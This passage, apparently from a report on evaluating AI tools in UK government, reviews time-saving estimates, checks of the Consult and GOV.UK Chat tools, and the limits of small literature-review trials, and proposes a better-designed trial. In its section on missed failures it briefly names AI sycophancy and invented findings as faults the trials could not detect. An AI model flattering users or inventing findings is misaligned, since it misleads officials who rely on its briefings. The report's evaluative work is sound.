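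A diary records how much time someone thinks they saved, which may be wrong. DBT's evaluators therefore planned to watch colleagues do the same task with and without Copilot (Chivite-Matthews, Rossi and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding the evaluations role in measuring the impact of AI interventions*). Timing people this way takes more work than collecting diaries, but it can correct their estimates.

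Checking AI briefings properly could easily use up savings of this size. Twenty-six minutes a day is 130 minutes over a five-day week. If an official spends ten minutes checking each of ten important claims in one weekly briefing, only 30 minutes of the saving remain. The check may still be worthwhile, but a department that has already counted the 130 minutes as a gain may be reluctant to allow time for it.

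### Tools whose output people checked

Consult, another i.AI tool, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. i.AI's *Insights* page summarises several evaluations in which people reviewed the tool's output. The largest covered more than 85,000 responses to a DWP consultation on benefits. The 125 reviewers left Consult's suggested themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and i.AI found no evidence of bias.

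The 73% may overstate Consult's accuracy, because reviewers saw its suggestions and spent only 19 seconds on each response. At that speed, they may have accepted plausible suggestions that they would not have made themselves. An evaluation with the Scottish government provides stronger evidence of Consult's accuracy. Expert reviewers went through each of more than 2,000 responses, and their overall ranking of themes differed little from Consult's.

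Consult's output is easier to check than a briefing because a reviewer can read one short response and judge its theme within seconds. Judging whether a briefing omitted an important study takes much longer. DSIT staff who used Consult's theme-finding software on 800 responses still had to read all of them to write the full report.

The team behind GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot for the public, measured answer quality separately from user satisfaction. For its trial in the government's app, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions and surveyed users about their satisfaction, receiving 45 responses. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) also lists separate studies of usage and answer speed. A department could evaluate a briefing tool in the same way, so that it would not pass just for being fast and popular.

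### Failures that these trials would miss

Neither BIT nor K4DD used matched prompts or an agreed list of essential points, so they could not have detected sycophancy or measured omission. A K4DD researcher might notice a missing study, but only if their own searches found it.

Trials this small would probably also miss rare faults. If a tool invents an important finding in 5% of reports, a set of 19 reports has a 38% chance of containing no invented findings (0.95¹⁹), and a single review like BIT's has a 95% chance. Neither trial planted false documents, so neither tested how the tools would respond to one.

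Both trials also ended once the document was finished. BIT asked officials what they thought of the drafts, but did not test what they had understood or whether reading the other review would have changed their decisions. The reviews differed in their findings about small firms, which would have made a good test.

### Old trials and current tools

These results are slow to appear. BIT published its comparison about 13 months after finishing it, and K4DD's paper took about as long. DBT (2026) published its evaluation of the Redbox trial on 28 September, 18 months after the trial ended. By then, both Redbox and the department had been replaced. The models tested, Claude 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, are all far behind those an office can use today.

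Some findings are certainly out of date. Avis and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT returned did not exist. Haman and Školník, who ran the experiment, firmly advised against using ChatGPT in research. Two years later they repeated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, found that the tool was very good at identifying real and influential papers, and strongly recommended it. BIT's researcher had to move between four tools, whereas a deep research agent can now carry out the whole process from a single question.

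BIT's 23% is therefore a poor forecast of how much time current tools would save, but its breakdown by stage is still useful. If a newer model had done the analysis and synthesis instantly, the other stages would still have taken 57 hours, about half the human total. An agent could also take over the searching and selection, leaving the 27 hours of revision. It is hard to predict whether revision would then take more or less time. Current models write better, but a reviewer who took no part in the research may need longer to check the draft.

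Problems caused by office rules and staff habits are more likely to persist than those caused by the model. A better model still cannot read confidential documents that staff are not allowed to upload, and officials may still mistake a chatbot for a search engine. K4DD's difficulty with new and little-cited subjects may also persist, since more recent tests found that models and search tools still favour older or more famous work.

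An office could get a more current answer by running a small trial. Six researchers could each write short reviews on the same two topics, using AI for only one, so that the office could compare each person's speed with and without it. Half would use AI first, and each topic would get three reviews written with AI and three without. Specialists would list the essential studies in advance, and assessors would count unsupported claims without knowing which reviews had involved AI. Twelve reviews would be too few to find rare faults, but the office would have separate results for time and accuracy from the tools it uses.
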